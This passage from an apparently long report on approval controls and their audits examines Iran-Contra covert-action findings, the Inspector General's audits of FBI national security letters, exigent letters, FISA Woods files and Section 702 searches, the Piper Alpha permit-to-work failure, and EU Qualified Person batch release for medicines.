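Walsh took much longer. He obtained the notes that Regan and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had taken at a meeting on 24 November 1986 only in late 1991 and 1992. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Edwin Meese III*, Meese told the president's senior advisers at that meeting that shipping the HAWKs without a finding might have been illegal, but that Reagan "did not know". Walsh concluded that Reagan and several others in the room knew this was false. Two days earlier, Secretary of State George Shultz had told Meese that Reagan had admitted he knew about the shipment. Walsh submitted his final report in August 1993, more than seven years after Reagan signed the December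 finding.

Even then, it was unclear whether Reagan had approved the August shipment beforehand. He first told the Tower Commission that he had approved it, then that he had not authorised it in advance, and finally that he could not remember. The commission thought he had most likely approved it beforehand, partly because he authorised the same kind of sale four months later. That is fairly weak evidence, because it shows what he would have said if asked, but not whether anyone asked him. His diary is better evidence, since on 23 August 1985 he recorded a call from McFarlane and some decisions that were "easy to make". But on 5 December, the day of the retroactive finding, he wrote that he wouldn't describe the hostage plan even in the diary, and Walsh's lawyers saw only extracts that the White House counsel considered relevant.

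Nobody could establish whether Reagan knew about the diversion. He denied it, Poindexter denied telling him, and North had destroyed the records that might have settled the matter. Walsh had to decide whether he could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but an auditor could have reported, without establishing what Reagan knew or remembered, that no written finding covered the CIA's help with the November flight.

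### What the 1991 law would have changed

In 1987 Reagan issued a directive that required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress put both rules into statute in 1991 and repealed Hughes-Ryan. The same Act contained the first statutory definition of covert action (Conner, *Intelligence Oversight*).

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* now covers all "departments, agencies, or entities" of the government, so its requirements apply to White House staff as well as the CIA. Brookings (2020) explains that if the president must act immediately and has no time for a written finding, he must record his decision in writing at the time and produce the finding within 48 hours. The finding must identify the agencies directed to take part and any third parties expected to participate or provide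 money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the finding should generally reach the intelligence committees before the operation starts.

Under these rules, the December finding could not have authorized the CIA's help after the fact. If Reagan had approved that help orally on the night of 21 November, the written finding would have been due by the night of the 23rd. The law might not have stopped the flight, because Hughes-Ryan already required a finding beforehand and Reagan's directive required it in writing, and the CIA met neither requirement before helping. But Sporkin could no longer have drafted a ratification, so the CIA would have had to admit a violation or hide it.

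The August and September shipments are a less clear case. The 1991 law would have applied to the National Security Council's staff, but Israel managed those deliveries, so lawyers could have argued about whether they were an American covert action.

The law would have made it harder, though not impossible, to keep the 1986 sales from Congress for ten months. The statute still allows for cases in which the president gives no prior notice, but he must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave none. But if the committees had received the findings, Poindexter could not have disposed of the evidence by tearing up one document.

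The reform probably would not have prevented the diversion. A requirement to identify third parties might have forced the White House to name Secord's private company, which handled the money, but it would not have stopped Poindexter from approving a use of the profits that the finding didn't mention.

### Urgent operations

One objection to strict rules is that they delay action when lives are at stake. The Tower Commission warned that nobody could make the National Security Council system as a whole immune from error without "paralyzing its capacity to act". At a meeting on 7 December 1985, Reagan said he could explain to the American people why he had broken a statute, but not why he had let the hostages die for fear of breaking one.

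The 48-hour provision largely answers this objection, because it lets the president decide orally and act at once. He only has to make a short record of his decision before the operation begins. An earlier bill published by the Senate Intelligence Committee had a similar exception for immediate action.

There wasn't much of an emergency in November 1985 either. Regan recalled that McFarlane had told Reagan about the HAWK shipment early in the month, and more than three days passed between North's call to the CIA and the flight. In January 1986, officials had a finding ready for signature four days after an Israeli official made the proposal.

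Secrecy is a more serious concern, but Reagan could have signed a finding before the flight and locked it in a safe. The administration argued that telling Congress would endanger the hostages, which was a reason only to withhold notice from Congress.

The exception leaves up to two days in which the only evidence of approval is the record made at the time, so an auditor should check the time on that record against an outside source such as a flight log.

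## FBI surveillance: the Inspector General's audits of approvals

This report includes surveillance, an intrusive power rather than a weapon, because the Justice Department's Inspector General has repeatedly checked whether the FBI followed its approval rules and has published the numbers. The Inspector General works inside the department but does not report to the FBI officials whose approvals he examines.

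### Who may sign a national security letter

A national security letter is a written demand for customer records that the FBI sends directly to a telephone company, bank, internet provider or credit agency. No judge reviews it. The FBI can use one to get lists of calls, account transactions or a full credit report, but not the content of calls or emails.

Until the Patriot Act passed in October 2001, about ten officials at FBI headquarters could sign these letters. The act extended the power to the heads of the 56 field offices, and the FBI later added a few other senior officials. Because dozens of officials can sign, this isn't strictly a sole-authority rule, but each letter needs the signature of one of them, and in most field offices only the head qualifies.

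The Act also made approval easier to give. Officials previously had to certify specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was working for a foreign power, but now they generally had to certify only that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation of international terrorism or espionage. By the FBI's count, it made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004 (one letter can contain many requests).

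A field office agent writes a memorandum explaining why the records are relevant. The agent's supervisor, the office's lawyer and a deputy head review it. The head of the office then certifies the relevance, initials the memorandum and signs the letter. The lawyers reported to the head of their own office, which weakened their check. When a colleague asked 22 of them whether they would approve a particular request, some said they would have approved it for reasons other than its merits.

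### The 2007 audit

In 2006 Congress ordered the Inspector General to examine how the FBI used national security letters, including any illegal use. The results appeared in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security Letters* (2007). The auditors visited Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco, four of the eight field offices that had made the most requests between 2003 and 2005. They picked 77 investigation files by judgment and read up to five letters in each, 293 in all. They compared the letters with the approval memoranda, the law and the records the FBI received.

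The auditors found 22 possible violations in 17 of the files, and FBI staff had reported none of them. During the same three years, staff across the whole FBI had reported 26 possible violations to the bureau's lawyers.

| | Reported by FBI staff | Found by the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All offices | 77 files in four offices |
| Possible violations | 26 | 22 |
| Due to FBI errors | 22 | 12 |
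| Due to errors by the recipient | 4 | 10 |

The FBI's database listed about 44,000 letters in terrorism and espionage investigations for the period, so staff reported roughly one violation for every 1,700 letters. The auditors found one for every 13 letters they read.

The second rate may not hold for the whole FBI. The auditors did not choose the files at random, so the sampling formula given earlier doesn't apply. All four offices were among the busiest, and the limit of five letters per file gave large investigations little weight. The auditors wrote that they had no reason to think these offices were unusual, which is weaker than evidence that they were typical. But even if the sample exaggerated the rate tenfold, there would have been more than 300 violations across the FBI, compared with the 26 that staff reported.

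Some of the violations had little to do with approval. In ten cases the company sent more than the FBI had asked for, or the wrong records, and nobody at the FBI reported it. In four others, the head of the office had approved a request for limited credit information, but the letter demanded a full credit report. Since the head initials the memorandum and signs the letter, he presumably signed two documents that did not match. Another letter went out 22 days after the authority for the investigation lapsed.

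The auditors also checked the paperwork behind each letter. In 22 of the 293 approval memoranda, at least one required reviewer had left no sign of review, and in four of these that reviewer was the head of the office. About a third of the memoranda lacked some required detail, such as whether the subject was an American.

The auditors could not fully determine whether an authorised person had signed every letter, because three of the four offices kept no signed copies and the fourth had started keeping them only in the last year of the period. No FBI policy required offices to keep copies. The signed originals had gone to the banks and telephone companies, where an auditor with the power to demand documents could still have looked for them. The Inspector General's first recommendation was that everyone authorised to sign these letters keep a file of signed copies.

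The auditors also compared the files with the central database that the department used for its reports to Congress. The files contained about 17% more letters than the database did for the same investigations. For the FBI as a whole, the auditors estimated that about 8,850 requests, or 6% of the total, were missing from the database, so it was not a complete list to sample from.

The Inspector General found no deliberate violations in the files and no criminal misconduct. He also thought that the FBI could have obtained the same information lawfully in most cases. In its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007), the FBI called the letters indispensable and welcomed his agreement about their value, though their value is a separate matter from whether staff had followed the rules.

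### Telephone records without a national security letter

The auditors also found that the FBI had obtained telephone records without any national security letter. The Communications Analysis Unit, a headquarters group that studied terrorists' communications, could not issue these letters itself and had to request them from an authorised office. Between March 2003 and December 2005, it instead sent three telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters", citing urgent circumstances and requesting records on about 3,000 numbers.

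Nobody who signed them had authority to sign a national security letter. Supervisory agents in the unit signed 711, its chiefs signed 12 and intelligence analysts signed two. Four were unsigned.

The unit had taken the wording from a letter that the FBI's New York office used in its criminal investigation of the September 11 hijackers. Agents there generally followed the letter with grand jury subpoenas. In its own version, the unit told the companies that a federal prosecutor's office already had the subpoenas and would serve them as soon as possible. Officials in the unit admitted to the auditors that this was untrue.

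FBI lawyers found out about the practice in late 2004. For nearly two years they advised the unit to use exigent letters only in true emergencies and to obtain proper letters promptly afterwards. They also offered staff to speed up the paperwork, but the unit never accepted. The FBI did not report the practice to the Intelligence Oversight Board, the presidential body that receives reports of possible violations. One of the 26 violations the FBI did report hinted at the practice, because it involved records that someone had obtained informally through this unit.

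In the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), several senior officials said they had not known about the exigent letters. One recalled learning of them from press accounts of the 2007 audit. Willie Hulon, who had run the Counterterrorism Division for part of the period, said he had "assumed that we were using the NSL legal process".

The unit's chiefs told the auditors they were confident that a proper letter or subpoena had eventually covered every request. But the unit kept no log and relied on the telephone companies to tell it which requests still lacked one. The auditors therefore chose 88 exigent letters at random and asked the FBI for the documents that covered them. For the first 25, the FBI produced unsigned copies of 14 national security letters, one of them dated 481 days after the exigent letter, and nothing reliable for the other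 11. The auditors stopped there because they had enough to reject the chiefs' assurance and finishing the sample would have taken much more work.

They also used subpoenas to obtain the companies' own copies of 474 national security letters and 458 grand jury subpoenas. But some of the documents concerned other requests, and the unit couldn't identify which ones related to the exigent letters.

The wrong person signed the exigent letter, and if an authorised official later signed a national security letter to cover it, that approval was late. The official could also be missing information, because the unit sometimes didn't mention that it already had the records. Some field offices complained to the FBI's lawyers when they learned this.

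The FBI's lawyers offered two defences, and the Inspector General rejected both. The first was that the bureau had to reconcile strict rules with its duty to prevent attacks. The Inspector General accepted that the FBI was under great pressure after September 11, but one of the FBI's own lawyers had heard that most of the letters did not involve emergencies. The second was that the law allows a telephone company to hand over records voluntarily when someone's life is in danger. But the FBI had not asked for voluntary help or described the danger in the letters, and nobody in the unit had relied on that provision at the time. Lawyers had found the justification afterwards, as they had in the Justice Department's defence of the 1985 arms shipments.

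The FBI's general counsel told Congress that one headquarters unit was responsible for the exigent letters between 2003 and 2006 (Caproni (2010), in *FBI's use of Exigent Letters*). But the 2010 review also found requests made without a formal letter. Glenn Fine, the Inspector General, testified that FBI staff had asked for records by email, by telephone, in person and on post-it notes. The 739 exigent letters are therefore a minimum count of how often the FBI sought records in these ways. The companies' records of what they handed over would have been a better starting point for checking whether the count was complete.

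The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI concluded it had to purge the records of hundreds of telephone numbers. The FBI had found no national security investigation open when it requested those records, so no authorised official could properly have certified that they were relevant to one.

### The Woods files

The FBI generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to listen to someone's calls or read their emails in a national security investigation. The judge who approves the surveillance depends on what the FBI tells the court, so the main risk is that the judge approves it based on false or incomplete information.

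The FBI adopted the Woods procedures in 2001, after errors in numerous applications to the court. They are named after Michael Woods, who helped devise them (Infosecurity Magazine, *OIG Lacks Confidence in FBI's Adherence to Woods Procedures*). The agent who requests an application must keep a "Woods file" with a supporting document for every factual claim in the application. The aim is to make applications "scrupulously accurate" (Horowitz, 2021, *A Message from the Inspector General*).

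In December 2019 the Inspector General reported significant errors in earlier applications and began an audit to find out whether such errors were widespread. The first results came in March 2020. According to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020), the auditors selected 29 applications from more than 700 that eight field offices had made over five years. Four had no Woods file. Each of the other 25 contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, averaging about 20 per application.

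The FBI and the department then reviewed the same applications themselves. Some of the apparent errors were filing failures, because the FBI had a supporting document but had not put it in the Woods file. By the time of the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), failures to follow the procedures in the 29 applications totaled over 400. According to the passage quoted by Lawfare, the FBI found the missing support for 209 of these only when it later searched its other records.

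The other half were errors in the applications. The Federalist (2021), a conservative magazine, reports 209 of them, four of which the department deemed material, meaning roughly that they could have influenced the judge. According to the national security blog emptywheel (2021), the news in the audit was that two of the material errors were new.

The department considered four of the 209 errors material, or about 2%. But a judge approves whole applications, and if each material error was in a different one, then 4 of the 29 applications, or about 14%, contained a material error. The department decided for itself which errors were material, although its own lawyers had helped prepare the applications. An outside auditor would need to see its reasoning for the 205 errors it considered minor.

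Even a perfect Woods file shows only that a document supports each statement. According to emptywheel, in the applications reviewed in the 2019 report, the FBI kept relying on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, after his main source had contradicted them on several critical points. A copy of a Steele report would show that he had made a claim, but not that his source had contradicted it. To find that omission, an auditor would have to look for evidence that the agents knew about and left out.

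After the first results showed that some Woods files were missing, the FBI tested for completeness by checking for a file behind every application on the court's dockets from January 2015 to March 2020. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications had a file that was missing in whole or in part.

That is under 3%, much lower than the 4 out of 29 in the auditors' sample. If the true rate were 3% and the sample random, the auditors would have had about a 1% chance of finding four or more such files. The eight offices may have been worse than the rest, or the FBI may have counted some files as complete that the auditors would have rejected. The FBI carried out the inventory itself, so an independent check of a few hundred files would have been worthwhile.

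Officials told Fox News that the failures came before the reforms FBI Director Christopher Wray made in March 2020. That is correct, but it also means the audit of the 29 applications provides no evidence that the reforms worked. The Inspector General made ten recommendations and questioned whether supervisors had been reviewing the files properly, since their reviews should have caught many of these failures.

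### Whether compliance improved

Inspector General Fine reviewed the FBI's use of national security letters again in 2008. According to testimony by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, his staff visited three field offices, re-examined files that FBI inspectors had already checked, and compared the two sets of findings. 6abc's *Audit finds more FBI privacy abuses* reports that Fine credited the FBI with significant progress but said some of the new measures were not yet fully in use or tested.

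The longest series of later audits concerns searches under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Section 702 surveillance has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Americans' messages to these targets end up in the same databases, where FBI staff can search for them without a judge's approval.

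The court criticised the FBI for repeated improper searches and poor records of searches for Americans. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI changed its systems in 2019 to make staff write a justification for each such search. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI to create an Office of Internal Auditing. Problems continued, and the FBI made further reforms in 2021 and 2022. The new office then found that 96% of searches complied with the rules, 14% better than in its first audit, according to HSToday.

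That figure came from an office inside the FBI that the director could close, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025) later reached a similar conclusion. It found that improper searches had fallen substantially since Congress tightened the rules in 2024, reversing an increase that began around 2016.

This is the best evidence that compliance improved, but the Inspector General was counting only improper searches that the FBI and the Justice Department had identified in their own reviews. The 2007 audit showed that such a count can fall far short of what an outside auditor finds. A drop in the number could reflect better compliance or less checking for mistakes, and distinguishing the two would require a new independent sample.

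By then the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had also closed its Office of Internal Auditing, according to a New York Times report relayed in May 2025 by The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance*. Gizmodo reported that the office's head, Cindy Hall, had been trying to expand its work but could not hire because of a government freeze, and that she abruptly retired. The Inspection Division took over the office's duties (The New American's *FBI Shuts Down Internal FISA Watchdog*). The staff who had specialised in checking lost their separate office, but the closure doesn't prove that checking stopped.

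An outside check also weakened in January 2025, when President Trump removed the Democratic appointees from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews surveillance. CAFE noted that this left the board with too few members to function.

The FBI's searches for Americans' data rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in the year to November 2025, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026). The increase does not by itself mean that more searches were improper. Citing the court, Patel told Congress in 2026 that over 99% of searches complied with the rules. He also said the FBI now had a "continuous double audit" of all searches.

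But the audit may have missed some searches. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of a secret ruling in which the court criticised the government's use of filtering tools. Staff could use these tools to narrow a broad search to one American's messages, and the system did not log this as a search. Such searches would have been missing from both the compliance rate and the annual count. The article argues against renewing the law. Details of the ruling are scarce, so the number of unlogged searches is unknown.

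Congress has argued mainly about who should approve a search. Critics want a court, rather than the FBI, to decide. Intelligence officials reply that this would make the programme less effective and endanger national security. In April 2026 the House passed a milder bill that would have required agents to get a lawyer's approval before a targeted search for an American's information, and to send a written justification for each search to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Auditors would then have had a second set of records outside the FBI. KIOS reported that the bill died in the Senate because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

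Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner were pushing for renewal before the new Congress met. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill. If Congress requires warrants for the FBI's searches, auditors could compare the searches with the court's list of warrants, but they would still need a complete log of the searches.

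## Piper Alpha: the permit-to-work system and its audits

The Inspector General found most of the FBI's violations by reading files. That method would have caught only some of the violations on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where an explosion on 6 July 1988 started a fire that killed 167 people. The platform's operator, Occidental Petroleum, had a written procedure for approving maintenance and returning equipment to service. Staff routinely broke it, and the people who were supposed to check did not report the violations.

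### How a permit to work operates

A permit to work is a paper or electronic form that authorises particular people to do a specific hazardous job. The Government of Jersey's *Permit to Work* calls the person who may issue a permit the "Authorised Person" and warns that a permit alone is not a complete safe system of work.

Work may not start until an authorised person has signed the permit. Before signing, that person should check that the crew has cut the equipment off from power and pressure, and that no other job conflicts with this one. An authorised person must sign again before the equipment returns to service. If the job runs past the end of a shift, staff suspend the permit and the equipment stays off. As with the FBI's letters, this isn't strictly a sole-authority rule, because several people on a platform can hold the authority to sign, but the job can't start and the equipment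 can't be restarted without a signature from one of them.

Accounts of the official inquiry describe these steps in Occidental's procedure for stopping or finishing a job:

1. The supervisor of the maintenance crew personally returned the permit to the operations representative responsible for the equipment.
2. Maintenance and operations staff inspected the work site together.
3. Both signed the permit, either suspending it until the next shift or closing it because the work was complete.

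### The evening of 6 July

Piper Alpha produced gas as well as oil. Some of the gas condensed into a liquid, mainly propane. One of two pumps injected this condensate into the oil pipeline while the other was on standby. On the morning of 6 July, staff took out a permit for maintenance on pump A, which had a vibrating drive coupling. They used a separate permit to test the pump's pressure relief valve, a safety device on its outlet pipework, and neither permit referred to the other.

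Technicians removed the valve early that afternoon. Normal practice was to close the open pipe ends with blank flanges, metal plates bolted over the opening. The technicians tested the valve but ran out of time to refit it. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry's report, the supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling operations staff how far the job had got. At the shift handover the crews discussed the pump but not the valve, and nobody had mentioned the valve in the control room or maintenance logs.

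Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and the operators couldn't restart it. They knew that pump A was out of service but that nobody had begun work on its coupling. Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, therefore think it was not unreasonable for the operators to consider using pump A. A production supervisor collected pump A's permit from the control room and signed it off, and the maintenance supervisor signed it a little later.

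The valve's permit was probably in the safety office, where staff filed suspended permits by trade rather than by location. The gap where the valve had been was about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres to one side. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) concludes that the operators could not have known the valve was missing unless someone had gone to look. The pump's isolation valves had no locks, so once the operators had reconnected the air supply, they could open the valves with buttons beside the pump.

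The first explosion came at about 22:00. Smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute, and at 22:20 the fire burst a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform. At least 81 men were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it slid into the sea. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two members of a rescue boat's crew.

The supervisors' signatures on pump A's permit were not missing or late. The approval failed because they gave it on incomplete information.

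### What the inquiry established and what it inferred

The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead a public inquiry, which sat for 180 days and heard about 260 witnesses. The inquiry had little physical evidence because officials thought recovering the equipment from the seabed was impractical. Nobody who directly saw the gas cloud or the explosion in the gas compression module survived, and neither did any of the platform's senior managers.

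Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Background*, separates the evidence from the theories. He managed the Aberdeen office of a consultancy that investigated the cause for the Crown, and wrote before Cullen reported. He treats it as known that both supervisors signed off pump A's permit. Those signatures and other signs of activity around the condensate system suggest that the operators then began to bring the pump back into service, but he treats this as an inference.

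Cullen also had to infer how the leak happened. He concluded that the most likely cause of the explosion was the escape of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate, over about 30 seconds, through a blank flange that nobody had tightened or tested properly.

One rival explanation was that liquid entered a gas compressor and wrecked it. Another was that ice-like deposits called hydrates stopped pump B and then blocked the pipe beyond its relief valve, which failed under the pressure. The Crown's lawyers accepted that the hydrate theory was technically feasible, but argued that survivors' evidence pointed against it.

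Even if the flange theory was correct, it was disputable who was at fault. Occidental's counsel blamed Terry Sutton, a contractor's technician who had died in the disaster, for fitting the flanges badly, but conceded, The Herald reported, that there was no direct evidence of how Sutton had fitted them. The Crown thought it theoretically possible that condensate had ignited inside the pipe and dislodged a flange that Sutton had fitted correctly.

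An auditor of the permit system would not need to determine what leaked, because two supervisors had signed off a pump that had no relief valve.

### How staff departed from the procedure

Cullen found that similar failures had happened before that evening. According to a summary by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, permits often lacked signatures or gas test results. Operations representatives often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the site, and maintenance supervisors often left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them over in person. The summary quotes a finding that the procedure was "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded".

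Macleod and Richardson report that the inquiry found the permit-to-work procedure inadequate, and that staff did not comply with it, staff did not have enough training, and nobody monitored it. In a 2013 speech quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*, Cullen said the system was inadequate but that staff had "habitually and frequently departed from" even that system.

In auditors' terms, the control was defective in both design and operation. If the crew had followed the procedure on 6 July, an operations representative would have visited the site and seen that the valve was missing. But he would have done this at the end of his shift, and Occidental had no set handover procedure to make sure he told his replacement. Full compliance would therefore have made the disaster less likely but not ruled it out. A requirement to cross-reference permits for the same equipment, or a physical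 lock on the pump, would have warned the night shift without relying on anyone's memory.

### Why the existing checks missed it

Within the company, the lead safety operator monitored the permit system. He reported no problems, and managers did not review the system independently. They took the lack of bad news as evidence that all was well. The missing signatures should have been obvious to anyone who read the permits, so either he read few of them or he no longer saw the gaps as a problem. Even a conscientious reader would have missed the other departures:

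| What staff did | How the form would look | How an auditor could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a signature or gas test result | Incomplete | Read the form |
| Signed without visiting the site | Normal | Watch the sign-off |
| Left the permit on a desk | Normal | Watch the end of the shift |
| Did not discuss suspended permits with the next shift | Normal | Attend the handover and compare the permits with the logs |

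Earlier in 1988, a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about the permit system with managers at a meeting at corporate headquarters. Occidental also failed to act on at least one audit finding. Piper Alpha's crew switched the fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that they would not be sucked into the intakes. A 1983 audit recommended ending this practice, but it continued, and on the night of the fire nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Cullen wrote, in a passage quoted by Blackmore (1995), that Occidental's top managers "said and believed all the right things" but did not make sure that the necessary actions were carried out.

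The Department of Energy inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Its inspectors examined a sample of items to judge the safety of the whole platform. Cullen allowed for the sampling but still found the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Vielvoye, 1990). The inspectors had missed deficiencies that he thought were easy to find. He blamed this partly on understaffing and poor guidance, but also doubted whether inspections of this type could ever assess how well a company managed safety. The department was not a disinterested inspector either, because it was also responsible for developing Britain's oil and gas (Scott and Bunn, *Piper Alpha*, 2018).

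The size of the sample was probably not the main problem. Suppose that operations representatives skipped the site inspection half the time. An inspector who watched five sign-offs would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one skipped inspection, since $1 - 0.5^5 = 0.97$. He could have read thousands of completed forms without finding any. (The calculation assumes that the crew behaved normally in front of him, which is optimistic.)

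The clearest warning came on 7 September 1987, when a contract rigger was killed during a lifting job on the platform. The night shift had improvised part of the work without the additional permit it needed, and the day shift had not passed on enough information. In a 2018 speech, Lord Cullen said that the board of inquiry into the death had not examined the quality of the handover between the maintenance crews' lead hands, and that the actions that followed had no lasting effect. Occidental pleaded guilty in the resulting legal proceedings, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, but made no substantial improvement to the permit system. So ten months before the disaster, the company had evidence of the same weaknesses in permits and handovers that later left the night shift unaware of the missing valve.

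### Safety cases and audits of practice

Cullen's report made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government promised to implement all of them. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Regulations made in 1992 require each operator to produce a safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards on an installation and shows that the operator can control them.

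Cullen wanted operators to audit their own safety management. The regulator would then review a selection of those audits and carry out more where it saw a need. He insisted that audits cover what people do as well as what they are supposed to do. For permits, he recommended that operators lock and tag isolation valves. He also recommended that operators and the regulator pay close attention to the training of contractors' supervisors. According to Hansard's *Offshore Installations*, he thought one standard permit system for the whole industry was unnecessary and impractical.

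The HSE's offshore division carried out some 20 company-level audits of safety management in about three years, according to Blackmore. The HSE's permit guidance, HSE (2005), covers the display, suspension and handover of permits and the return of equipment to service, but is not compulsory. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists insufficient monitoring and unauthorised staff performing permit functions among the common failures of these systems. The Institution of Chemical Engineers warned against treating a permit system as a "charm", as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*.

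The number of audits and the content of the guidance are evidence of effort, but they don't show how often crews now follow the procedure. The new regime also didn't make every company's own checks reliable. A later review of drilling installations, published by the Danish Working Environment Authority, criticised a lack of rigour in some companies' monitoring and audits.

To measure compliance, an auditor would have to compare the forms with the work. Macleod and Richardson suggest following a live job across several shifts, looking at systems with several permits open at once, and auditing at night. Pump A would have met all three descriptions. The auditor could also visit the equipment listed on each suspended permit, which on the evening of 6 July would have led him to the missing valve.

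After the event, an auditor can apply the completeness test to restarts. He would use control room records to list every machine that returned to service, then look for every permit that affected each one. An auditor who started from pump A's permit instead would have found two signatures and no obvious fault.

### When the procedure does not fit the job

Occidental's crews reasonably complained that the procedure required operations staff to inspect work sites with the maintenance crew at the end of the shift, when those staff were also handing over to their replacements. The platform was also unusually busy on the day of the disaster. Steve Rae, a survivor whose account appears in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), listed drilling, structural changes, maintenance and night-time diving among the work under way that day.

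Workers may also have had little chance of getting a bad procedure changed. Tombs (1990) argued that companies treat people without managerial authority as having no legitimate say in how to keep work safe. The technician's experience fits this argument, since his complaint at headquarters produced no substantial improvement.

But the clash at shift change doesn't explain why workers left out gas test results or improvised a lift without a permit. The crew's shortcut of leaving the form on a desk was also no substitute for the procedure, because the next shift didn't learn from it that a valve was missing.

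An auditor should therefore record each departure as a breach, even if there was a good reason for it. Otherwise staff can change the rule to suit themselves without approval from anyone with authority. The auditor should also ask the crew why they departed from the procedure and report the answer separately, as a possible design defect. Telling the operators to try harder would not have helped, because they could not be in two places at once. Managers could have ended maintenance work half an hour before the operators' handover, or changed the procedure openly and found another way to warn the next shift.

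## Medicines: batch release by one Qualified Person

European medicine manufacturers must keep each batch off the market until a named specialist, the Qualified Person (QP), certifies it. A batch is the quantity a manufacturer makes in one run. Every pack carries the batch number, so an inspector can later compare what the company sold with what the QP certified.

*Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires every manufacturer to have at least one QP. The QP must certify each batch in a register. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, sets out how to do this. Britain kept the rule in its own law after leaving the EU.

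### What the signature covers

A medicine normally needs two approvals before anyone can sell it in the EU. First, a public authority grants a marketing authorisation, which specifies how the company will make the medicine and what tests each batch must pass. A QP then certifies that each batch meets those terms and that the company followed good manufacturing practice. The QP does not decide whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks.

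Release has three steps. Staff check how the company made and tested the batch, the QP certifies it, and the warehouse moves it into saleable stock. A company may employ several QPs, but the one who certifies must belong to a manufacturer or importer named in the marketing authorisation. No factory manager, however senior, can sign in the QP's place. For some vaccines and blood products, a government laboratory must also clear the batch, so an auditor would look for two approvals.

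The directive requires a QP to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and normally to have two years of practical experience. According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, this experience should cover the analysis and testing of medicines, and one year is enough after a five-year course. The national authority must also register or approve the QP, depending on the country.

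These qualifications don't make her competent to certify every product. A QP who has spent ten years on tablets may know little about vaccines, and the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2015) gives her a professional duty to decline products outside her experience. An auditor should therefore check her training record as well as her name.

### What the QP may delegate or take on trust

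Under Annex 16, the QP must personally ensure three things before she certifies a batch, none of which involves examining the medicine. The manufacturing licence must permit certification, the company must have met any additional national requirements, and the register must record the certification.

She is responsible for 21 other matters, including whether the records are complete, whether the test results meet the specification and whether investigations into odd results have gone far enough. She may delegate this work to trained staff or outside firms, but she needs continuing assurance that she is right to rely on them.

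This is probably unavoidable, because one factory may make the active ingredient, another may press the tablets and a third may pack them, often on different continents. Each EU site that does part of the work has its own QP, who confirms that part in writing. The certifying QP may rely on these confirmations if a formal agreement divides the responsibilities. She may also rely on audits by outside firms if somebody has assessed and approved the reports in writing.

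A laboratory in the EU must analyse each batch of imported medicine again, unless the EU has a recognition agreement with the exporting country. The company may take the samples at the foreign factory, but it must then show that they represent the imported batch, partly by testing random samples after import.

The QP may also certify a batch that departed from the approved process, but only if the departure was unexpected, the medicine still meets its registered specifications, and an assessment concludes that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. An inspector should check whether the same "unexpected" departure keeps recurring across batches, because that means the company has changed its process without permission.

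### What the EU reform changes

The EU is replacing the 2001 directive. The European Parliament adopted the new law on 25 November 2026 (Loyens & Loeff, *EU Pharma Package Approved*, 2026), and it enters into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). The existing rules continue until December 2028, when most of the new law will start to apply (Europa Press, *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*).

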